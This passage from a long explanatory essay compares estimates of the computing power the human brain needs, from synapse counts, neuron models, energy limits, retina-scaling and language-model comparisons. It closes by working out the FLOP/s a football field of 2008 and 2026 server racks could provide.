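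The high case has ten times as many synapses, each receiving one spike a second, which gives 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. At 100 FLOP each, these require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simulating every neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model takes another 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and learning takes the same again, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Values about halfway between Carlsmith's extremes, in orders of magnitude, give a middle case, which he doesn't work through himself. If 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses each receive 0.3 spikes a second, about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive every second. At ten FLOP per arrival, processing them takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Simulating every neuron with Izhikevich's equations takes another 10¹⁵, and so does learning, at ten FLOP per arrival, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

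| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All arrivals per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arrival | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Cost of arrivals (FLOP/s)** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Cost of neurons' responses (FLOP/s)** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Learning, FLOP per arrival | under 1 | 10 | 100 |
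| **Cost of learning (FLOP/s)** | under 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | 2–3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith drops the factor of three because the inputs are too rough to justify it, and gives his range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He also admits that the three compute estimates are so similar partly because he didn't make them independently. He started from one FLOP per arrival and checked how much a margin of ten or a hundred times would cover.

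If a football field of servers provides 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figure in the Duke passage, then the low case needs about 1/3,000 of a field, the middle case about 1/30, and the high case three fields.

### What Carlsmith concludes

The central figure quoted earlier, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, comes from this range. Carlsmith thinks it would probably be enough to match human performance, given the right program, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal judgements, and he says neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low figures.

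The claim is that 10¹⁵ is enough, not that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith compares the brain to the only bridge across a river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough for another bridge, but a better engineer might build one with far fewer.

His figure is nearer the middle of the range than the top because he finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one. Neurons often duplicate each other's work. Recordings show that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can follow about ten underlying variables, so a program might not have to represent every cell. The brain also had to evolve from slow, unreliable parts, fit inside a skull and run on very little energy. An engineer with faster parts might avoid much of the complexity these constraints caused.

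He also tries the method on a machine whose capacity is known. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip, has about 20 billion transistors and ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high, since the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. Counting synapses doesn't necessarily overestimate the brain, because we don't know whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic unit. A model at the wrong level can also leave out something essential, making the estimate too low.

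### Whether a single neuron is a network in itself

The strongest argument for higher estimates concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine their inputs in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, which the simplest models leave out by treating them as passive wires. One study of living rats found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. If each branch does its own processing, a neuron may be more like a small network than a single unit.

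Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why computation in dendrites might not add much arithmetic. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch can work only on the inputs attached to it. If a simple neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes about 1,000 FLOP and converting the total into a response takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and does its own conversion. The branches take 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20, which makes 1,120 in all. The branched neuron can respond to its inputs in more complex ways, with 11 percent more arithmetic. Even if every input had its own branch, the neuron would need only about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple one.

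However, Amodei's calculation assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts operations for an input only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second per input, that is one FLOP per millisecond for the whole neuron. If 100 branches each needed a 10-FLOP conversion every millisecond, the dendrites would take 1,000 times as many operations as the arriving spikes. That is a million FLOP/s per neuron, the same as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and Carlsmith's high case is large enough to include it.

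A 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues suggests much larger numbers. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron responds to random inputs at its synapses. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to imitate the model neuron well, and it captured 94.6 percent of the variation in the model neuron's voltage. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from how those receptors behave.

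Carlsmith calculated that the deep network performs nearly 10 million multiplications and additions for every millisecond it predicts, and Beniaguev thought the calculation looked about right. That makes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. A brain built this way would need 20,000 football fields of servers at the density given in the Duke passage.

The seven-layer network is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it shows how much computing one particular imitation of a neuron took. Reproducing the neuron's contribution to thinking may take far less. Carlsmith draws an analogy with a supercomputer forecasting a hurricane. The forecast may need an enormous amount of computing, but nobody could use the hurricane to run the supercomputer's other programs. Similarly, a neuron may be hard to predict without being able to do everything a seven-layer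 network can.

The computation needed to imitate a neuron also depends heavily on the method. Beniaguev and colleagues reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it copied, with nearly the same output. They expect that a smaller network might do as well, and they published their data so that others could look for one. Their network also predicted every spike and the exact voltage, which may be more than the rest of the brain uses. The detailed model is itself a computer simulation, and nobody knows how faithfully it represents a living neuron.

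Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a living neuron to do something that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence for higher estimates. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, is very sceptical that it would work.

### Dettmers's estimate

Dettmers had estimated a similar total, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning. That is nearly two million times what he thought the fastest computer of July 2013 could do in practice. He used the estimate to argue that a technological singularity, in which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence, was unlikely this century.

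Dettmers objected that Kurzweil's estimates relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and treated neurons as little more than switches. Researchers had since shown that dendritic spikes matter to information processing. He compared a neuron with dendritic spikes to a convolutional network (a type of artificial network common in image recognition) with two convolutional layers. He thought that when a spike in one branch amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches, it does something similar to the step in which such a network picks out its strongest signals. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out most of what proteins and genes do inside the cell.

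The estimate is a lower bound only on the computation needed to model the brain in his way. A process inside the cell adds to the computation needed to match human performance only if performance depends on it and a program can't achieve the same effect with less computation. Many of the processes he left out are also slow. Biologists call a gene's response rapid if it happens within minutes, and a program would not have to recalculate something that slow thousands of times a second.

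Dettmers's inputs also contradict each other. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest figure. But he puts three quarters of the neurons in the cerebellum, with an average of 25,000 synapses each, which would give that region alone about 1,600 trillion. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny cells with few connections. The cerebellum simulation that ran on Japan's K computer had 68 billion neurons and only about 80 synapses per neuron.

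Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum. Carlsmith notes that a very small number of people have no cerebellum, and that some of them reportedly have close to normal intelligence, though others are severely impaired and the reports are disputed. He still includes the cerebellum in his own estimate, since some human skills probably depend on it. But if a person can reason fairly well without a cerebellum, the amount of computation needed to imitate one is a poor guide to how much reasoning requires.

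Dettmers warned against using brain simulations to predict AI because they reproduce activity without showing what it is for. The same objection applies to his own method, since he estimated how many operations a neuron's machinery performs without knowing what most of that machinery contributes.

### The limit set by the brain's energy

Physics offers a check that doesn't depend on any model of the neuron. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* explains that this is because physical processes never destroy information, so a computer that erases a bit has to push it into its surroundings, where it ends up as heat.

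Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This is an overestimate, since perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep.

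To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must also assume that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain achieves each time it erases a bit. Then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would always be enough. The limit is lower if the brain's operations resemble a computer's. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and the brain could perform at most about 10²¹ of these a second. Existing designs for 8-bit multipliers erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹.

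The assumption could be false, because a computer can calculate without erasing anything. If it multiplies 3 by 5 and keeps the 3 along with the answer, it can recover the 5, so no information is lost. In principle, a machine that always worked this way could do a great deal of computing while erasing almost nothing, and Landauer's limit would not constrain it.

Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed doubted that the brain computes without erasing bits, mainly because it uses so much more energy than Landauer's minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Engineers have found it extremely difficult to build machines that avoid erasing bits, and a warm, noisy brain that relies on drifting chemicals seems unlikely to manage it. Carlsmith finds this argument stronger than the one from Landauer's limit itself. It also suggests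 a lower limit on the brain's computation. The brain breaks down at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of its chemical fuel, ATP, each second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to accomplish as much as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Dettmers's total and the scaled-up Beniaguev network are both close to the limit. If neurons carried out those calculations as 8-bit FLOP, they would erase 9 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²² bits a second, respectively, which is more than 20 watts could power even at perfect efficiency. So either the brain gets the same results in some way that ordinary arithmetic describes badly, or these estimates include a lot of work that the brain never does.

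### Which inputs matter most

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range of 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. If Carlsmith's assumption about erased bits holds, the top of that range is more than a thousand times too high. The range from 10¹³ to 10²¹ is still wide, and some inputs contribute far more to its width than others.

| Input | Carlsmith's range | Highest divided by lowest |
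|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| Learning, FLOP per arriving spike | under 1 to 100 | over 100 |
| FLOP/s for one neuron's response | 100 to 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Anatomists and physiologists could in principle measure the first two inputs exactly, but that would narrow the range of estimates by at most a factor of 100. The choice of model for the neuron's response matters much more. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained needs 20,000 times as much computation per neuron as Carlsmith's highest figure, which accounts for most of the difference between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹.

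The table omits another large factor because Carlsmith assumes from the start that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Some modellers instead update every synapse at every step of the simulation, usually a thousand times a second. At one FLOP per update, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as at one FLOP per spike. This is the main reason Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons is so much higher than 10¹⁵. Carlsmith regards updating idle synapses as an engineering problem, but it is a real problem on chips that can't easily skip those updates.

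Shorter time steps would require even more computation. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Updating every synapse in a human brain every ten microseconds would take between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare, or that the owl achieves it by combining many less precise signals.

To judge whether a model of a neuron is good enough, researchers need to know what the neuron is for, and in most of the brain they don't. The exceptions are mostly small circuits in simple animals. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster keep up a rhythm that drives the stomach muscles, and fairly simple models reproduce this rhythm well. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, points out that most of these models fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth changes from one rhythm to another. In locusts, one neuron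 helps the animal jump away from approaching objects. The electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body is intricate, but researchers think it amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying, which a program could do directly in a handful of operations.

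## Comparing the brain with machines that do the same work

A program that calculates logarithms can replace the locust's neuron without imitating its internal workings, and the same reasoning applies to whole regions of the brain. The estimator finds a region whose job a program already does, measures how much computing the program uses, and divides that by the region's share of the brain. If a program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to replace 1 percent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

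The method avoids the arguments about dendrites and idle synapses, since the program only has to produce the right results. But it assumes that the program does what the region does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much work per gram, or per neuron, as the region.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and he had been writing vision programs for robots since the early 1970s. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, has four steps:

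1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

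An instruction is close enough to a FLOP for an estimate this rough. At the Duke passage's density of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per football field, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain would take up a thousandth of a field.

Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, a tenth of what is required to run Izhikevich's simple equations. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time.

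The method of scaling from the retina to the whole brain has changed more than the retina calculation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, which gave 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he calculated a billion operations a second for the retina and scaled that up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

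Moravec also used chess to support his estimate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain with one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If it was one part in 3,000, the same match would put the brain at about 10¹⁶ instructions a second, so the chess result is weak support for 10¹⁴.

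### Kurzweil's and Drexler's regions

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ for matching the brain's performance also came from this method. In his 2005 book he put Moravec's estimate beside two others. Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, estimated that it takes 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

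He thought the estimates corroborated each other because they were so close. But they agree less closely than they seem to, because the 0.1 percent for hearing is a minimum. If the true share is 1 percent, the estimate for the brain falls to 10¹³.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to neural networks in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He took networks that did a narrow task almost as well as people, calculated how much computing power each would need to work at human speed, and guessed what fraction of the brain's activity the same task would occupy. Dividing the computing power by that fraction gives an estimate of the computing power needed to match the whole brain.

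| Task | Network's computing (FLOP/s) | Guessed share of the brain | Implied figure for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into 1,000 classes, ten a second | 10¹⁰ | 1/1,000 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10⁹ | 1/1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1/100 | 10¹³ |

The shares are the weak point, and Drexler invited readers to substitute their own. For images, he noted that the visual cortex makes up more than 10 percent of the brain and assumed that the network's work would occupy about 1 percent of that cortex. He thought a share above a tenth of the brain or below a thousandth would be hard to defend for the early stages of vision that such networks resemble. If the network uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, those limits put the brain between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ FLOP/s.

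Suppose the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. Then transcribing speech, which takes a machine 10⁹ FLOP/s, should occupy only a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons, fewer than Moravec attributes to a housefly. Sorting images should occupy about 860,000. Drexler considered shares this small implausible across so many different tasks. He concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably had at least the raw capacity of a brain and perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much.

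This comparison has an advantage over counting synapses because Drexler's figures come from networks that run on real chips. The figures therefore partly account for the time chips lose waiting for data, at least if a full-scale system would lose the same proportion of time.

### Does the program do what the region does?

Moravec's program finds edges and movement, but the retina does more. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. The estimate of 10⁹ instructions a second for the retina leaves these abilities out, so it is too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

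Newer programs are designed to reproduce the retina's output, the spikes in the optic nerve, and they need far more computing. One network from 2019 predicts the responses of salamander retinal cells to natural scenes with a correlation above 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each fibre of the optic nerve, or 10¹³ for a human retina. A 2017 network trained on primate cells captures about 80 percent of the explainable variation in their responses, using about 10⁸ FLOP/s per fibre, or 10¹⁴ for the retina. The two whole-retina figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

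The computation per cell in the salamander network depends heavily on how many cells share the image processing. Predicting a single cell takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but most of that is image processing that the network can reuse for other cells. Carlsmith's figure of 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre assumes that 2,500 cells share this processing. In a typical experiment only 5 to 15 do, and at that level of sharing a human retina would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than his central figure for the whole brain.

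Both networks probably use much more computing than the retina's job requires. The salamander network spends 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on black-and-white images 50 pixels wide. With about half that computing, an image classifier can process ten colour images a second, each 224 pixels wide, and name the objects in them, a task that includes finding their edges. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If he is right, the higher estimates would require the functions Moravec left out to need 10,000 times as much computing as the ones he included. Carlsmith finds that surprising and treats the retinal networks as only weak evidence for a higher figure.

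The same difficulty is worse for the visual cortex, because nobody can list everything it does. In mice, the activity of its first stage, V1, also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. In recordings of 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Kate Storrs, another of Carlsmith's experts, said that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

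The networks of that time weren't fully human-level at naming objects either. They matched people on a standard test with 1,000 categories, but people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including individual objects such as a particular mug. When researchers tested several networks on a new set of everyday photographs, the networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percent.

Estimating the brain's computing from the visual cortex requires guessing how much of the region the task uses and how far the program falls short of human performance. If a classifier uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain, devotes 1 percent of its capacity to naming objects, and does so no better than the classifier, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex is instead a hundredth of the brain (Carlsmith's range by neurons is 1 to 10 percent) and matching a person would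 take ten times the classifier's computing, the estimate rises to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Does all brain tissue do similar work?

Moravec's last step treats the brain as 100,000 retinas, but this ratio depends on which part of the retina he counts. In a version the Foresight Institute quotes, he counts only the 0.02 grams of tissue that process the image, and the brain is 75,000 times heavier. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the whole retina at 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times heavier and cuts Moravec's estimate to about 4 × 10¹².

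Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina to the whole brain using other measures. The columns on the right give the brain's FLOP/s (or instructions per second, for Moravec) under each of the three retina estimates.

| Scaled by | Brain divided by retina | Moravec's program | 2019 network | 2017 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
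| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The choice of measure changes the answer by up to a factor of 1,000, and the choice of program by up to 100,000. At the Duke density, the estimates in the table range from a hundred-thousandth of a football field to a thousand fields.

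Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain are built differently, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that volume is the fairer measure because evolution can produce either two small neurons or one large one with the same materials and energy. Neither measure is reliable across the whole brain, since the cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only 10 percent of its mass. The Texas simulation that Kurzweil used gives 10¹⁵ when scaled by neurons and nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ when scaled by mass.

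It isn't clear whether the retina does more or less work per gram than the rest of the brain. It probably learns less than the cortex, and its cells have fewer connections. Signals mostly pass through the retina in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of loops. These differences suggest that the cortex may need more computing per gram than the retina does. Moravec argued the opposite. He thought evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Drexler agreed and thought that allowing for this would bring Moravec's figure for the brain below 10¹³. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it wasn't particularly simple compared with other circuits.

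Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than counting synapses and spikes, but he takes estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low.

### The computing that language models use

Today's language models do far more of what people do than the programs Moravec and Drexler had, so they are the natural machines to compare with a brain. The computing they use is also easy to estimate. To produce a token, a model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number that depends on the text so far and adds the result to a running total. That makes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. (Some writers treat the multiplication and addition as one operation and count 1.)

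Many large models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so the FLOP per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. According to their developers, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion, while Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February, has 744 billion and activates 40 billion. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 397 billion and activates 17 billion. All the parameters still have to be in memory, so these models need much more hardware than their FLOP/s alone would require.

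A model with 100 billion active parameters, more than any of these three, needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Writing 10 tokens a second takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so a field with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could in theory run 50,000 copies. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky long insisted that ordinary computers were already fast enough for AI. *Beyond AI* (2007), in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, puts the speed needed on Minsky's view at 10¹¹ operations a second, which was the speed of a top-end PC at the time. The 100-billion-parameter model uses 20 times as many operations a second.

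Ten tokens a second is about three times as fast as a person talks, but people also think without speaking, and a model that reasons before it answers writes many tokens that the user may never see. In 2022, Boaz tried to allow for this in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. Speech alone comes to about 200 tokens a minute, or some 10,000 an hour. Unspoken reasoning adds more, and a reliable system might need to make 10 to 100 attempts and pick the best. Boaz estimated that simulating one person would take 100,000 to a million tokens an hour. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, that is between 6 × 10¹² and 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

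Boaz expected that a system able to replace workers in many remote jobs might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters, all of them active. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the same token rates would require between 6 × 10¹⁴ and 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a range that includes Carlsmith's central figure. Kimi K2.5 activates about 1/300 as many parameters as Boaz's low estimate.

Long documents add to the computation needed because a standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long requires 10,000 times as many. Boaz pointed out that an employer wants a worker who remembers last week and last year, whereas GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, could take in only about three pages. Developers have since found ways to handle long texts with less computation, but memory on that scale still requires extra computation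 that the 2 × 10¹² figure leaves out.

To estimate the brain's computing needs from these figures, we need to know what share of the brain a language model replaces. Steven Byrnes, who argued that a gaming PC could run human-level AI, put the language areas at about a tenth of the cortex. If the model with 100 billion active parameters does the work of those areas at 10 tokens a second, the whole cortex would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At Boaz's highest token rate, it would need 6 × 10¹⁴. Both figures are below 10¹⁵, which is consistent with Carlsmith's view that 10¹⁵ would probably be enough.

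Equating a language model with a tenth of the cortex is hard to defend if the model also writes programs and proves theorems, since people presumably use much more than their language areas for that. If the model replaces half the cortex, the estimate falls by a factor of five. However, the language areas may also do things that no model does yet, which would raise the estimate. Drexler could compare an image classifier with a region known to handle images, but no region of the brain has a job that matches a language model's.

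### Why there is no single crossing point

Machines have caught up with people at very different amounts of computing depending on the task, whereas Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts show computers climbing steadily towards the level of a human brain and reaching it on a particular date. Moravec rated a person's ability to do general calculations at less than one instruction a second, so by that measure even the first electronic computers were far ahead. Drexler's speech network came close to human performance at 10⁹ FLOP/s and his translation network at 10¹¹, while Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² to beat Kasparov. These figures differ by a factor of more than a trillion, and they cover only tasks on which machines have caught up.

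The AI systems of 2026 are just as uneven. Mathematicians had worked for decades on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, before OpenAI published a solution on 8 September. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

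If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. A model with 100 billion active parameters writing 10 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the agents together would have used 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a fifth of the capacity of the field in the Duke passage. Over 88 hours that is about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ten weeks. If the model was ten times as large and wrote ten times as fast, the brain would need 20 years. In either case, the agents would have used no more computing than one mathematician's brain does in a career, on a problem that many mathematicians had failed to solve. If these guesses about the model are roughly right, by this test the hardware for human-level intelligence already exists.

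The results differ on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions.

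Small error rates matter more in a job than in an exam, because mistakes accumulate. Boaz gave the example of a model that gets each step of a conversation right with 95 percent probability. If the errors are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps without one.

More computing doesn't close this gap evenly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. A football field of servers could let every model reason a hundred times as long and still leave many of those mistakes. Whether the field counts as human-level therefore depends on the work. An employer who needs a proof can check the attempts by computer and ignore the failed ones, but an employer who needs gauges read all day has to consider the model's worst answers.

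## Calculating what a football field of servers provides

The Duke passage's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a football field of servers, which we have used in the comparisons so far, is badly out of date. To replace it, we need the field's area, the number of racks that fit on it and the speed of each rack.

An American football field, including its end zones, is 120 yards long and 53⅓ yards wide, or about 5,350 square metres. A modern AI rack covers about 0.64 square metres, but access aisles, pipes and cables also take up room. At 2.5 to 3 square metres per rack, the field would hold 1,800 to 2,100 racks, or roughly 2,000. Summit's 250 or so cabinets were packed slightly more tightly, at about 2 square metres each, and a field would hold about 2,600 at that spacing.

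### The field in 2008

At the speed Lehrer gives, each of Blue Brain's four cabinets could perform 5.7 × 10¹² operations per second. Two thousand such cabinets would have reached 1.1 × 10¹⁶, which is 11 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, servers filling about a tenth of a football field would have had the raw speed in 2008.

Memory was a tighter limit. A Blue Gene cabinet of that generation held roughly half a terabyte of memory and drew roughly 25 kilowatts, so the field would have had about one petabyte and needed about 50 megawatts. Storing Markram's 500 petabytes would have taken 500 fields.

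### The field in 2026

Nvidia's GB300 rack contains 72 accelerators. Each can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so a single chip's theoretical speed exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate. A rack's theoretical speed is 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly twice the Duke passage's figure for a whole field, and the total for 2,000 racks is 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

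Nvidia advertises 360 petaflops for the same rack instead of 180. The higher figure applies only when half the entries in the data are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. The lower one, called the dense figure, is a better guide to performance on ordinary programs.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Nvidia rates its rack at 288 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, which comes to 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the field. The field would reach 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough for synapses.

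| 2,000 racks | Blue Brain cabinets, 2008 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Speed divided by 10¹⁵ | 11 | 360,000 | 580,000 |
| Memory (petabytes) | about 1 | 74 | up to 149 |
| Power (megawatts) | about 50 | 305 | 360 |

The rise in speed since 2008 is partly due to less precise arithmetic. Scientific machines such as Blue Gene normally use 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the Vera Rubin field would reach only 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 420 times the speed of the 2008 field, rather than 50,000 times, and only about twice the speed of LineShine. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, so it is much more energy-efficient at 64-bit arithmetic than the field would be.

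Carlsmith's high case, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, needs about one Vera Rubin rack. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, scaled up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, needs nearly six fields of GB300 racks, or four-fifths of a field of Vera Rubin racks if 8-bit numbers are precise enough. The field falls well short only for detailed simulations, such as Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5, which requires 10²² FLOP/s and would need 17 fields of Vera Rubin racks even with 16-bit numbers.

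### Power, space and cost

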